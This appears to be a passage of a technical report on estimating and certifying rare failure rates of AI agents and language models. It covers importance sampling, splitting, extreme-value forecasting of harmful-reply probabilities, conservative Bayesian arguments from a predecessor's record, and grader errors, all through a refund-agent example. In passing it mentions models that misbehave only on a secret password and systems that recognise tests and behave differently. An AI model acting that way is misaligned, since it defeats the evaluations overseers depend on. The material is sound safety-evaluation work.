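With 1,000 weighted replies per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities around 10^−4 from 500 replies. An ordinary sample of 500 would contain a failure that rare only about 5% of the time.

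The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so it tests the method only down to probabilities of roughly 10^−4. The method also produces much smaller estimates that ordinary sampling can't check, such as 5 × 10^−12 for Phi-4 on one request. An unsafe copy that rarely produces some kind of harmful reply would give an estimate this low.

The estimates also depend heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one of 25 rewordings it was 19%. A tester can therefore learn little about similar requests from a precise estimate for one. The method also requires the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies. For the refund agent, the tester would also have to simulate the customer's side of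 the conversation.

### Splitting

Splitting divides one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. For the refund agent that might refund every order in the database, the shop writes a score for how close a run has come to doing so, based, for example, on how many customers' orders the agent has opened and whether it has prepared a bulk payment. The shop then sets six levels of the score, with the refund of every order as the sixth.

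The tester starts 1,000 runs, and perhaps 100 of them reach the first level. The tester discards the other 900 and copies the 100, each from the moment it reached the level, until there are 1,000 again. The copies continue with new random choices, and perhaps 100 reach the second level. After six stages, the estimate is

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(level 6, given level 5).

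If each factor is 0.1, p is 10^−6. Each factor has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. If the stages were independent, the six variances would add up to about 0.054, giving a relative error of √0.054, or about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision, while splitting uses 6,000 partial runs.

The true error is usually larger, because many of the copies come from the same earlier runs. If all 1,000 runs in the last stage descend from two or three early ones, they contain much less information than 1,000 independent runs.

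Splitting also depends on the score. If a high score doesn't make the disaster more likely, copying high-scoring runs doesn't help, and the tester may reach a stage that no run completes, which makes the estimate zero. A score that describes only one route to the disaster is more misleading. Suppose nine-tenths of the disasters come from a single mistyped command, in runs that look harmless until that moment. The tester keeps discarding such runs and copying others, so the estimate will probably be around 10^−7 and, as with a poor importance sampler, will look precise.

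Copying also achieves nothing if the request alone determines the outcome, because every copy has the same request. The tester then has to alter each copy's request slightly and keep the change only if the score stays above the current level. A related method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes random changes to whole texts and favours the versions that a judge scores highly. According to Angell and colleagues, that paper's experiments measured the readability of stories, not safety failures.

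### A benchmark for rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, were the first to define the problem formally for language models. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular target token when given random input. They used small models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or sequences of Spanish tokens. The model always chose its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input.

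Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind to obtain reference values. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling with that many runs would almost always give an estimate of zero.

They compared four methods:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* makes a token more common in the input if it tends to raise the target's score. It treats each position separately, so it can't exploit combinations, such as a target that wins only if the last two tokens match.
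- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. It can find combinations.
- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. In this way 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the method counts how many of them would produce the target.
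- *Gaussian Logit Difference* measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score, and extrapolates from a normal distribution how often the gap closes.

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than QLD, which did better than the normal distribution. The normal distribution was hardly better than giving the same answer for every token. The simpler importance sampler did better on the smaller models, while the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

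QLD is accurate only if the two parts of the activations are independent. The shop would make a similar assumption if it multiplied the failure rates of its agent and its payment filter. Wu and Hilton are still interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but each output's probability is easy to estimate at about 2^−256. A successor that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password would be just as hard to catch by searching.

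The setting was far simpler than any real test. Each input token was independent of the others. The failure was a single token, which a developer could easily block, whereas an unchecked refund results from many steps.

### Estimates of zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the penalty was

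p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, but an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not have the true probabilities, which are what the developer wants to find out.

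They propose the penalty

∫ (t − p)(t + s)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small number s keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much more the formula penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high receive about the same penalty. With α = 2 and s = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's penalty. Parulekar and Liu also weight the penalties so that the same relative error counts about equally at 10^−9 and at 10^−5.

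They also apply splitting to the model's final activations instead of its input, because activations can change by arbitrarily small amounts, while text can change only by whole tokens. They record the activations for 65,536 inputs and fit a heavy-tailed distribution to them. Then they start with 2,000 sets of activations, keep the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, and copy them. They move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the current level. Since each level keeps 40% of the sets, reaching a probability of 10^−6 takes about 15 levels.

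Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, after correcting an error in the published QLD program. At α = 1.5, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate, and this penalty is lenient on overestimates. The choice between them therefore depends on whether overestimating or underestimating is worse. A shop worried about losing its whole database would probably prefer QLD, since underestimating that risk would be worse.

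Splitting still relies on the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. On hexadecimal strings, it severely underestimated some probabilities, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails. The reference values are also uncertain, because a token with a probability of 10^−9 should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, giving its measured frequency a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu say their method estimates risk and does not certify safety. They tested it only on models with up to four layers.

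### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A developer may also want to know how risky the worst request will be in a deployment much larger than the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from each request's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred, but elicitation probabilities can show that one request is far riskier than another even if neither has produced a failure.

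Suppose the shop measures the probability of an unchecked payment for each of 1,000 requests. The riskiest 1% all have a probability of at least 10^−8, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10^−4. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4 while the requests became ten times as rare. If this pattern continues, one request in 10,000 has a probability of at least 1%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10%. The shop would therefore expect a substantial risk of an unchecked payment in a deployment of 100,000 requests, even though running each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have shown none.

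The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values approach one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type and convert each elicitation probability e into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln e).

For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above ψ should then be close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one request in n should exceed:

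ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

In one set of experiments, they forecast how likely Claude models were to give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests was to produce the harmful output.

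These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to make forecasts for 90,000. The average error over all forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the rest were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

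They were more accurate at predicting how many requests would exceed a given elicitation probability, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of whether any request would exceed an elicitation probability of 50% were correct three-quarters of the time.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test. The fit uses only ten values, so it can change considerably from one sample to the next, and the sample may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where a straight line fits. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution.

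Even with perfect measurements, the ten riskiest requests may not reveal a separate kind of failure. The shop's 1,000 requests would have a 0.01% chance of including the earlier one-in-ten-million request. If they didn't include it, the forecast would be the same as for a successor that handles that request correctly.

Angell and colleagues combine such forecasts with importance sampling, to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer runs. If a share G of requests has an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − G^n. They measured G on 30% of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. But the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split put rewordings of nearly every original request in both groups. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about much larger deployments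 or unfamiliar requests.

### Calculating instead of sampling

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. They study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution.

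The algorithm calculates how the whole distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network. It describes the values at each layer by their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. It calculates each layer's numbers from those of the layer before. Tracking more cumulants improves accuracy in wide networks but takes more computing.

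In networks with 256 values per layer and two hidden layers, the algorithm's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the network's last step so that its average output was the probability that a value exceeds 3. The algorithm estimated probabilities near 2 × 10^−6 with a relative error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. That many samples would include such an event only about 1% of the time. The algorithm remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities fell to roughly 2 × 10^−8.

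The paper proves that the method is accurate on average over networks with random weights, if the networks are wide enough and use polynomial functions between layers. Trained networks are different because training selects their weights to work together. When the method was used to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than the usual training on samples. The paper suggests that this may be because the weights stop being random as training proceeds.

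They think an algorithm for trained networks would probably need the record of how training selected the weights. They conjecture that, with that record, calculation could match or beat any other method of estimation. A developer who fine-tunes a successor would have the record, but no such algorithm exists yet. Real requests also don't follow a distribution that anyone can write down as a formula.

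### Which results can serve as certificates

Importance sampling can provide the upper limit on p that a certificate of safety needs if the tester can prove that no failing run has a weight above some number W. Then p is at most W times the share of runs that fail in the test distribution. After n runs without a failure, the rule of three limits that share to about 3/n, so with 95% confidence

p < 3W/n.

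With W = 1, this is the ordinary zero-failure bound. With W = 0.001, 3,000 clean runs are enough to certify that p is below one in a million. But every possible failure must then be at least 1,000 times as common in the test as in use. This is possible only if all the failures lie among requests that make up at most 0.1% of traffic, and the tester has to know this beforehand.

Sometimes the tester does know it. Suppose the shop's software lets the agent refund several orders at once only if the request comes from a staff account, and staff requests make up 0.1% of traffic. The agent then shouldn't be able to refund the whole database at once on any other request. The shop can draw all 3,000 test runs from staff requests and certify that this disaster happens in fewer than one request in a million, provided the restriction works.

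Importance sampling can show that a successor is dangerous even without a limit on the weights. The estimate is never negative and equals p on average, so the probability that it is at least 20 times p is at most 5%. With 95% confidence, p is therefore more than a twentieth of the estimate. If the estimate is 10^−4, the shop can conclude that p is above 5 × 10^−6 and reject the successor if the tolerance is one in a million. The same argument works for splitting with levels fixed in advance. The argument gives no upper limit on p, because an estimate can be far too low most of the time and still equal p on average.

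| Method | What the tester has to assume | Certified limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a proven limit on weights | Every failure lies where the limit holds | Upper |
| Other importance sampling, and splitting with fixed levels | The weights or stages are correct | Lower only |
| QLD and splitting on activations | A fitted or simplified distribution holds far beyond the data | None |
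| Extreme-value forecast | The trend among the riskiest requests continues | None |
| Calculation with cumulants | The network behaves like one with random weights | None |

The last three methods can still help a developer decide where to look. A high forecast is a good reason to investigate before release, but a low one can't replace the runs that weren't done.

### Samplers tuned on the predecessor

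Reusing a sampler that worked well on the predecessor is risky when testing a successor, because the sampler concentrates on the failures that the predecessor had.

In the earlier example, the successor's failures moved from requests with a pasted order confirmation to gift orders without one. Both systems fail on 0.02% of requests. The shop's sampler puts a confirmation into half of the test requests. In 10,000 runs, the predecessor fails about 100 times. The successor fails about once, because the sampler makes requests without a confirmation half as common as usual. For the successor, 36% of tests of this size show no failure, whereas an ordinary sample of 10,000 would miss the new failures only 14% of the time. The sampler thus makes the successor look much safer than the predecessor, although their failure rates are equal.

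A more specialised sampler does even worse. If it puts the text into 99% of requests, 98% of tests with 10,000 runs show no failure by the successor.

The weights correct this only on average. If the successor fails once in the first test, that failure has a weight of 1.98 and the estimate is about right. If it never fails, the estimate is zero because there is no failure to weight.

Splitting has the same problem if the shop chose its score by studying how the predecessor failed. Angell and colleagues build the unsafe copy from the model under test, so their sampler isn't outdated. But they find the direction to remove by comparing known types of harmful and harmless requests, so a new kind of failure unrelated to refusal may be as rare in the copy as in the original.

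The shop can first search the successor for new failures, then rebuild the sampler around them. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for failures can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights. The search may still miss something, so the shop should also draw part of its sample from ordinary requests. If half of the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, and finding a new kind of failure takes at most twice as many runs as it would with ordinary sampling alone. For a tolerance of one in a million, a certificate that covers unknown kinds of failure would then take about six million clean runs instead of three million.

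## How far the predecessor's record counts

A predecessor in daily use collects real runs without any extra testing. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop's old refund agent handles three million requests in 300 days. The successor would need as many clean runs to certify that it refunds the whole database less than once in a million requests. The shop might therefore argue:

1. The predecessor handled three million requests without the disaster.
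2. The shop has good reasons to think that the successor is no worse.
3. Therefore, the successor causes the disaster less than once in a million requests.

The record supports a claim about the predecessor if the requests were independent and the shop would have noticed a disaster. Extending that claim to the successor requires the successor to be no worse, which the shop only believes. Suppose the shop is 99% sure, and the remaining 1% is the chance that fine-tuning introduced a fault that causes one failure per thousand requests. That possibility alone makes the average failure probability at least ten in a million.

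Regulators accept similar arguments. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions the American 510(k) procedure, which simplifies approval for a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires a modified system to be at least as safe as before. Littlewood and colleagues found no earlier work on what such a belief formally implies, and set out to calculate it.

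### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a prior for both systems that specifies how plausible every pair of failure probabilities is. Hardly anyone could justify so much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the successor is no worse". Many priors fit these beliefs, and the assessor uses the one least favourable to the claim. The 90% is a degree of belief, unlike the confidence level of a certificate.

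Zhao and colleagues used this method to obtain the figures of 69 and 476 million miles mentioned earlier for self-driving cars. For the lower figure, the assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, who have 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The least favourable prior puts the 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% on a car very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The odds in favour of the safer car are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. After n miles without a fatal event, the odds have grown by a factor of

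e^(n × (1.09 × 10^−8 − 1.09 × 10^−10)).

This factor reaches 19/9 after 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the factor must reach 171, which takes 476 million miles.

### A predecessor with a known failure rate

The simplest case with two systems is one in which the shop somehow knows the predecessor's failure probability, p_P, exactly. Say it is one in a million, and the shop is 90% confident that the successor is no worse. Before the successor has any runs, the least favourable prior puts the other 10% on a successor that fails every time. The average of the successor's failure probability, p_S, could therefore be as high as

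0.9 × p_P + 0.1 × 1,

or about 10%. A few runs rule out such an extreme successor. After n clean runs, the least favourable possibility is a successor that fails about once in n requests, because a worse one would probably have failed already and a better one would do less harm. For large n, the worst-case average is about p_P + 0.039/n. With 99% confidence that the successor is no worse, it is about p_P + 0.0037/n.

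| Clean runs of the successor | Worst-case failures per million, 90% confident | Worst-case failures per million, 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| 1 million | 1.04 | 1.004 |

The shop gains a great deal from its belief, because 100,000 clean runs on their own would certify only that p_S is below 30 in a million. But the 1.4 in the table is an average, and there is still a 3.8% chance, down from 10% before the runs, that the successor fails about 11 times in a million.

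The worst-case average never falls below one in a million, however many runs are clean, because a successor that is "no worse" than its predecessor can still be exactly as bad.

A shop may care more about getting through the next week than about an average. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the lowest probability that a system's next m runs are all failure-free. It works for any set of beliefs of the form "p lies between these two values with this probability", and for past records that contain failures. In the refund example, the predecessor has a 93.2% chance of getting through a week of 70,000 requests without a disaster. Given 90% confidence that the successor is no worse, its chance of doing the same is at least 83.9% before any runs, 87.0% after 10,000 clean runs and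 91.3% after 100,000.

The least favourable prior depends on the claim. After 100,000 clean runs, it puts the doubt on a successor that fails about 11 times per million runs if the claim is about the average, and about nine times per million if the claim is about the coming week. If the claim is that p_S is below some limit, the prior puts the doubt just above that limit. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another gives results that are too optimistic.

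### When the predecessor's failure rate is uncertain

Littlewood and colleagues also studied the more realistic case in which the assessor has only an upper limit on p_P. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that p_P is at most 0.1%, and 90% confident that the successor is no worse. The two beliefs may be wrong in different cases, so the assessor can count on only 89% confidence that both are true. Before any runs, the successor's worst-case average failure probability is 11.1%.

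The next table gives this average after clean runs, with and without the added belief that the predecessor might be unable to fail.

| Belief that the predecessor is perfect | 10 clean runs | 1,000 clean runs | 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.47% | 0.036% | 0.0037% |
| 95% | 0.42% | 0.0061% | 0.00061% |

Without the further belief, the claim for the successor stops improving at 0.1%. Littlewood and colleagues consider this too cautious to be useful, and recommend that assessors also state how likely the predecessor is to be much better than its limit. Belief in perfection can be reasonable for a simple safety program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to justify for a language model, which can produce almost any output.

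An assessor with enough data could instead state a complete distribution for p_P. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the same distribution as the prior for the successor is optimistic, even if the successor is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the predecessor's failure probability averages 0.1%. After 100,000 clean runs of the successor, reusing the predecessor's distribution gives an average failure probability of 0.0009% for the successor, whereas the worst-case average is 0.0026%.

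Clean runs quickly rule out a very bad successor, but not a moderately bad one. If we believe the successor is no worse than its predecessor, it may have improved on a very bad predecessor just enough to survive the test, or it may have failed to improve on a very good one. Reusing the predecessor's distribution for the successor ignores the first possibility.

### A new version of a self-driving car

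Zhao and colleagues applied the method to a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatal event, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. They asked how far the new version must drive before the assessor can make the same claim about it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it doesn't need to drive at all. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it must drive about 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence, about 170 million.

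For 99% confidence, the least favourable prior consists of three cases:

- *Both versions are 100 times safer than human drivers* (89%).
- *Both are slightly more dangerous than human drivers* (10%).
- *The old version is almost perfect, and the new one is slightly more dangerous than human drivers* (1%).

The old version's clean miles are evidence against the case in which both versions are dangerous, but not against the case in which only the new version is, because an almost perfect old version would have produced the same record. Only the new version's miles can make that second case less likely. At 80% confidence, it starts with a probability of 20%, and by the formula of Zhao and colleagues the new version then needs at least about 160 million miles, however far the old one has driven.

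The new version thus needs more miles than the old one did, although the assessor thinks it is probably at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version needed only 69 million miles because the assessor was already 90% confident that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. For the new version, the assessor has stated only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. If separate evidence supports the same 90% confidence in the new version, the assessor should add that belief to the analysis instead of ignoring the old version and starting afresh.

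A longer record for the old version can even increase the number of miles the new one needs. At 99% confidence, the new version needs no miles once the old one has driven about 93 million without a fatal event, but it needs some again if the old one has driven more than about 14 billion. A car only 100 times safer than human drivers would probably have had a fatal event by then, so the old version is more likely to be almost perfect. An almost perfect car is harder to match, and the assessor's belief doesn't rule out that the new version is worse in exactly this case.

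Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, found this reversal with every form of the belief they calculated results for. They also show that a longer clean record for the old system doesn't lower an assessor's confidence in the improvement if the assessor can justify the same confidence whatever the old system's true failure rate. They warn against choosing a form of belief because it gives a better number.

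All these calculations treat the runs as independent, which is doubtful for a record from live traffic. An attack on the shop may bring hundreds of similar requests in one afternoon, followed by months without any. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for such doubts in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and find that more clean runs can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if it was too weak at the start. A long clean record also fits a system whose failures come in rare but long bursts, and such a system can still fail too often overall.

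### Where the stated confidence comes from

The results depend heavily on the stated confidence that the successor is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had expressed this confidence as a number. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, since programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. In the refund example, lowering the confidence from 90% to 50% raises the worst-case average after 100,000 clean runs from 1.4 to 3.8 failures per million. It also leaves a 22% chance that the successor fails about 14 times in a million.

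Salako, Strigini and Zhao would base the confidence that an update is no worse than its predecessor on how often similar changes have made earlier systems worse. Such a history rarely supports very high confidence. If a developer has made 50 updates and none raised the failure rate, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful updates is still 5.8%, which supports a confidence of about 94%. Reaching 99% would take 299 harmless updates. The developer would also have to know that each update was harmless. For failures that occur once in a million requests, finding that out takes millions of runs per update, which the record was supposed to make unnecessary.

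Better evidence can come from the way the developer changed the system. Salako, Strigini and Zhao give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. The new system can then fail only where the old one would have failed too, whatever the old failure rate was. The shop could do this by putting a filter between its old agent and the bank. However, safety additions have occasionally made systems less safe, and the agent might respond to a blocked payment by trying something worse. Fine-tuning doesn't give the same assurance, because it can remove failures on one kind of request and create them on another.

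Even replacing a part with a more reliable one can make the whole system worse. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the new part may fully meet a specification that misdescribes what the system needs from that part.

### Whether a small change is a safe change

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under this rule, the shop cannot claim most of the predecessor's record on the grounds that it changed only a few weights. Salako, Strigini and Zhao find the rule understandable but too strict. They concede that a small change can greatly reduce reliability, but say that this is rare, so the old record should still count, though somewhat less.

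They give no figures for how rare it is, and there is reason for caution because the LoRA updates described earlier changed many decisions outside their declared regions. Those decisions were answers to ordinary test questions, so they don't show how often an update causes a disaster. But even an update that leaves 99.9% of decisions unchanged could cause the shop's disaster a thousand times as often as the shop allows.

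A separate safety system may make the predecessor's record more relevant. A self-driving car, for example, can have a simple backup that brings it to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this backup might keep the car's overall safety roughly constant while developers retrain the main driving software. They call this only a first approximation, because the retrained software makes different mistakes and the backup may not catch them as often.

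### How Waymo approves a new release

Waymo, which operates driverless cars, repeats its original approval analysis before every safety-relevant software update, new area of operation or new type of vehicle, according to *Safe to Deploy*, the company's own summary of its approval criteria. A good record therefore doesn't exempt a new release from review.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and the predicted rate of collisions. The evidence comes from tests of the exact combination of hardware and software under review, and from earlier releases whose driving data "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". Waymo can rely more or less on each source depending on how much has changed.

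Waymo predicts a new release's collision rate by combining real and simulated collisions and near-collisions from testing and past operation. It compares this rate with that of human drivers and checks whether the new release does worse than earlier ones. For rare severe accidents, Waymo assesses how the car performs in situations with a high potential for injury, and considers how often the company still discovers new such situations. A list of dangerous situations can be used to test many releases, but an old release's success in them doesn't show that the new one will succeed.

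Favarò and colleagues publish no targets and no formula for weighting the older data. A steering committee reviews the results for all twelve criteria and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how strongly an approval supports the claim of "no worse". Favarò and colleagues also say that the criteria are not sufficient by themselves and depend on the company's other safety processes.

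Approval can come with limits. Waymo may introduce a release gradually, cap the miles it drives, and divide those miles among cities according to how well the company understands the conditions there. Waymo monitors the cars during the introduction and can suspend the service. The cap limits the expected harm while the new release builds its own record.

The refund shop could calculate such a cap. The predecessor's failure probability is one in a million, so it causes an expected 0.07 disasters in a week of 70,000 requests. If the shop is 90% confident that the successor is no worse, and 10,000 test runs have been clean, the worst-case average is 4.9 failures per million. The successor can then handle about 14,000 requests before its expected number of disasters also reaches 0.07. If all of those go well, it has 24,000 clean runs, the worst-case average falls to 2.6 per million, and the next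 stage can cover about 26,500 requests at the same risk.

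## When test runs differ from actual use

The cap on the shop's first stage relies on 10,000 clean test runs, so it is only as good as their resemblance to the 14,000 real requests that follow. The same is true of every bound described so far. A bound limits how often a checker reports failures under the distribution that the testers sampled. Four things can separate that figure from the failures customers will experience:

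- *Different inputs*: requests in use come in other proportions than in the test, or are of kinds the test lacked.
- *Dependent runs*: the runs share requests or other circumstances, so they contain less information than their number suggests.
- *A faulty check*: the grader flags good runs or passes bad ones.
- *Recognised tests*: the system picks up signs that it is in a test and behaves differently because of them.

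More runs of the same kind don't fix any of these.

### Dependent runs

In the earlier example, the shop gets 3,000 runs by repeating 100 old requests 30 times each. How precisely these runs estimate the failure rate depends on how similar repeated runs of the same request are. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, r, which is 0 if repeats are no more alike than runs of different requests and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + 29r times what it would be with 3,000 independent runs. At r = 0.2, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 441 independent runs, and at r = 1, as one from 100.

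Repeating requests in testing can greatly weaken a certificate. If each request either always fails or never does, 3,000 clean runs spread over 100 requests show only that fewer than 3% of requests fail. With 3,000 different requests, the same number of clean runs would show that fewer than 0.1% fail.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of an assignment under pressure to reach a goal, accounts for dependence between runs of the same task with a task-clustered bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and includes all the runs of each task drawn. It recomputes the failure rate for each redrawn sample, and the middle 95% of these rates form the interval. The method needs some failures, because if every run is clean, every redrawn sample is clean too and the interval shrinks to zero.

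### How false alarms swamp a rare failure

A grader has two error rates. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of failures it catches, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good runs it flags. If the true failure probability is p, the grader flags a share

q = sp + f(1 − p)

of all runs. The table shows what happens in a million runs with a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one good run in a thousand.

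| True failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, the flag rate is about a hundred times the true failure rate. This also makes changes in the failure rate hard to detect. If the failure rate doubled, the number of flags would rise from about 1,009 to 1,018, while chance alone moves such a count by about 32. Even if the shop knew the old rates exactly, detecting the doubling from flags would take about 136 million runs, compared with 1.6 million for a perfect grader.

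In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model grades a daily sample of what users see. Because violations are rare, they tune the grader mainly to avoid false alarms and accept some loss of sensitivity.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

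p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply this correction to language models that act as graders, measuring s and f on cases that people have also labelled. The correction works well for common failures. When only one run in 100,000 fails, it subtracts a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from a flag rate of 0.1009%, so even a tiny error in f ruins the result. To measure f to within one in 100,000, people would have to label about 38 million good runs.

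A certificate must also allow for uncertainty about the grader. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the tolerance ε into a flag rate,

ε′ = f + (s − f)ε,

and then subtract a margin. Part of the margin covers chance in the large sample that only the grader has labelled, and the rest covers chance in the small sample that people labelled to measure s and f. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, and the grader catches 45 of 50 known failures and flags 9 of 450 good replies. Then ε′ is 6.4%. With 10,000 graded replies and 95% confidence, the successor passes if the grader flags fewer than about 5.2% of them, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 3.7%. Most of the margin comes from the uncertainty about f.

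The same procedure has almost no statistical power when the tolerance is one in 100,000. Even a successor that never fails would pass less than 5% of the time, given a million graded runs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% measured on 10,000 good runs.

People can remedy this by checking the flagged runs. Reviewing about 1,000 flags from a million runs is feasible and leaves only the nine real failures. The shop then has to allow only for failures that the grader missed. For unchecked payments, a program that reads the log would work even better, because it should raise hardly any false alarms.

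Missed failures are harder to notice because they leave nothing to review. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied graders for agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. On one batch, the grader flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen correction could not recover the true rate. If a grader catches only one failure in five, 3,000 clean verdicts only put the failure rate below 0.5%, not below 0.1%. The shop can find out how many failures its grader misses by having people read a random sample of the runs that passed, or by planting known failures, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

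Both error rates also depend on what the grader reads. The successor writes shorter replies than its predecessor, and a grader that was reliable on long replies may do worse on short ones. The shop should therefore measure s and f on the successor's own runs.

### Inputs that are rare in tests and common in use

Suppose 1% of the shop's requests contain a pasted order confirmation, and the successor pays unchecked on 2% of those. Its failure probability is 0.02%, well within the 0.1% tolerance. Once fraudsters discover the trick, such requests might rise to 30% of traffic. The failure probability would then be 0.6%, which exceeds the tolerance, so the certificate that was correct for last month's requests would no longer hold.

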